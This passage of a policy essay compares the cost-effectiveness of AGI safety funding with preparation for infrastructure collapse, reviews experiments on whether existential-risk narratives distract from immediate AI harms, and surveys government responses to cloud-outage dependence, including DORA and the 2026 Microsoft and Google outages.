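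Model 1 uses an average probability of 3% a year for the loss of a tenth of the world's industry, because it includes solar storms, nuclear pulses, cyberattacks, pandemics and conventional wars. At that rate, the chance of at least one such loss in five years would be 14%. None has happened since 2021, but that is the most likely result even if the estimate is correct.

Denkenberger and colleagues looked for combinations of pessimistic inputs that would make AGI safety the better use of the next dollar. They had to change seven inputs in Model 1 and four in Model 2. This is reassuring about the inputs they changed, but those all concerned loss of industry, and they left the assumption about returns alone. They did not test the AGI part of the model in the same way, because they had adapted it from an earlier project that discussed its uncertainties.

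The authors also had an interest in the result. Denkenberger works for ALLFED, which develops this kind of preparation and had done nearly all the work counted as complete in the model. On ALLFED's website, Denkenberger and colleagues present the 50% to 88% range as a sign that the work is urgent. They say in the paper that two of the four authors had also published on AGI safety, and one of the four produced the less favourable model. Even so, someone outside the field still needs to repeat the exercise.

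An announcement from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, where Denkenberger was a researcher, summarises the result more modestly. It says that AI safety should receive more money in total, but that work on electricity failures would generally be better value now because so few people do it. That conclusion holds despite most of the criticisms, because $30 million is only 1% of the $3 billion assumed for AGI safety in the model. Both figures are from 2021, however, and the case for the programme would weaken once someone had paid for its cheapest parts.

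### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Priorities depend on attention as well as cost, and some critics think warnings about extinction take up too much attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public debate handles such risks, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". El Louadi similarly complains that such warnings distract from surveillance and job losses.

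Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

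Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. In the second, their ratings of how much such harm would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment.

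In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few chance results in either direction are unsurprising.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people worry less about other problems. They don't show what happens after years of such headlines, or whether a minister who worries about superintelligence funds fewer inspectors of ordinary software. Hoes was rightly cautious in telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

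The immediate harms in the study also included bias, misinformation and job losses. It did not cover power cuts or dependence on a few suppliers, so it provides little evidence about whether fear of superintelligence draws attention away from infrastructure. Enthusiasm for AI may draw more attention away from infrastructure than that fear does. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, says that Britain's plans for technological independence have focused on AI and to some extent neglected older problems, especially in cloud computing. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports her remarks alongside the government's list of investments, which includes £500 million for a sovereign AI fund and £1 billion for AI hardware.

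### What governments are doing

Most governments haven't chosen one framing. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which RAND published in 2024. It covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in climate, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. RAND considers both the risk that AI could disempower people and the risk that it could worsen other dangers, including failures of critical infrastructure. But the assessment is organised by hazard, so it has no chapter on a general failure of infrastructure. The law also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, whatever its cause, which is closer to the systemic view.

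The European Union has separate laws for the two concerns. Under the AI Act, companies whose models pose "systemic risk", as the Act defines it, must evaluate and test those models, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties largely follow the agent-centred programme of looking inside the AI company.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, follows the systemic framing. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must test their systems, report major technical failures and plan how they would leave an important technology supplier. European supervisors can also inspect the suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

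The failure of one Google data centre shows why such rules exist. On 20 October 2026, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), a power problem at the site in London affected 38 of Google's cloud services. The financial company Revolut had trouble with card payments, transfers and currency exchange across Europe. DORA makes firms assess their dependence on a supplier, but it doesn't limit how many firms may choose the same one. Even if each bank had a sensible plan for moving to another provider, the plans could fail if every bank tried to move on the same day.

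After the Microsoft outage in November, British politicians called for a wider range of suppliers, and the Liberal Democrats asked for a plan to stop relying on a few large American companies. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, told Breese that leaving Microsoft and Amazon immediately would be impossible. He recommended spreading critical services across at least a couple more cloud providers. On this view, a British monopoly would be no safer than an American one. France has gone further by varying its suppliers and building its own office software, La Suite, for public servants.

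Variety doesn't necessarily reduce the average amount of disruption. Suppose 100 hospitals use one email provider, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for a day. If they split evenly between four equally reliable providers, each hospital still has a 1% chance of losing its email. A failure somewhere becomes about four times as likely, but it affects 25 hospitals instead of 100. The patients benefit only if the other 75 can help, for instance by taking urgent referrals, so the hospitals need to arrange that in advance.

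Governments also need to know what they depend on. During the outage, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, said the government had been unable to tell her committee how much it spent on digital technology or with whom (UK Parliament, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*, 2026). The Document Foundation's *Questions for Public Administrations* (2026) calls for a public audit of such dependence, with a deadline, a budget and a named person in charge. The foundation promotes open-source software and wants governments to buy less from Microsoft, but an audit would be useful whichever software they chose afterwards.

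Accounts of the damage were already inconsistent. Quinn reports in *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk, minister claims* that Ian Murray, the minister who answered for the government, told the Commons he was unaware of any delays in the health service. Breese, citing the medical journal BMJ, reports cancelled appointments and operations, including caesareans. A government that doesn't count such cancellations will find it hard to judge how much a backup is worth. Murray accepted that the incident could have been more serious if it had lasted longer.

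Some fallback plans worked. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026), a written answer from 1 December, says business in the Commons chamber went ahead on the day of the outage and Parliament's services were back to normal by 18:00. Parliament's digital staff are now reviewing how members and employees could keep working if the usual services were unavailable.

Australia had more warning than most countries. UA.News' *Australia warned of risks of dependence on Microsoft before outage*, citing ABC News, reports that an independent review published in February had called failures under single-supplier agreements rare but potentially catastrophic, while rating the overall risk as medium. A week before the outage, the government, Microsoft and other companies had practised responding to a cyber incident. During the outage, the government used a clause in its agreement with Microsoft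 that gave Australia priority in the recovery. Negotiating such a clause is sensible for one country, but it moves other customers back in the queue and would be worthless if every government had one.

These responses mostly depend on the electricity staying on. The British government does advise households to keep a battery or wind-up radio, and Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, told the House of Lords that it was planning how to communicate during power and digital outages. In a long blackout, the radios would be useful only while broadcasters had fuel for their generators. Denkenberger and colleagues' shortwave network is meant for such a blackout, and at $5 million it would cost less than 1% of what Britain has put into its sovereign AI fund.
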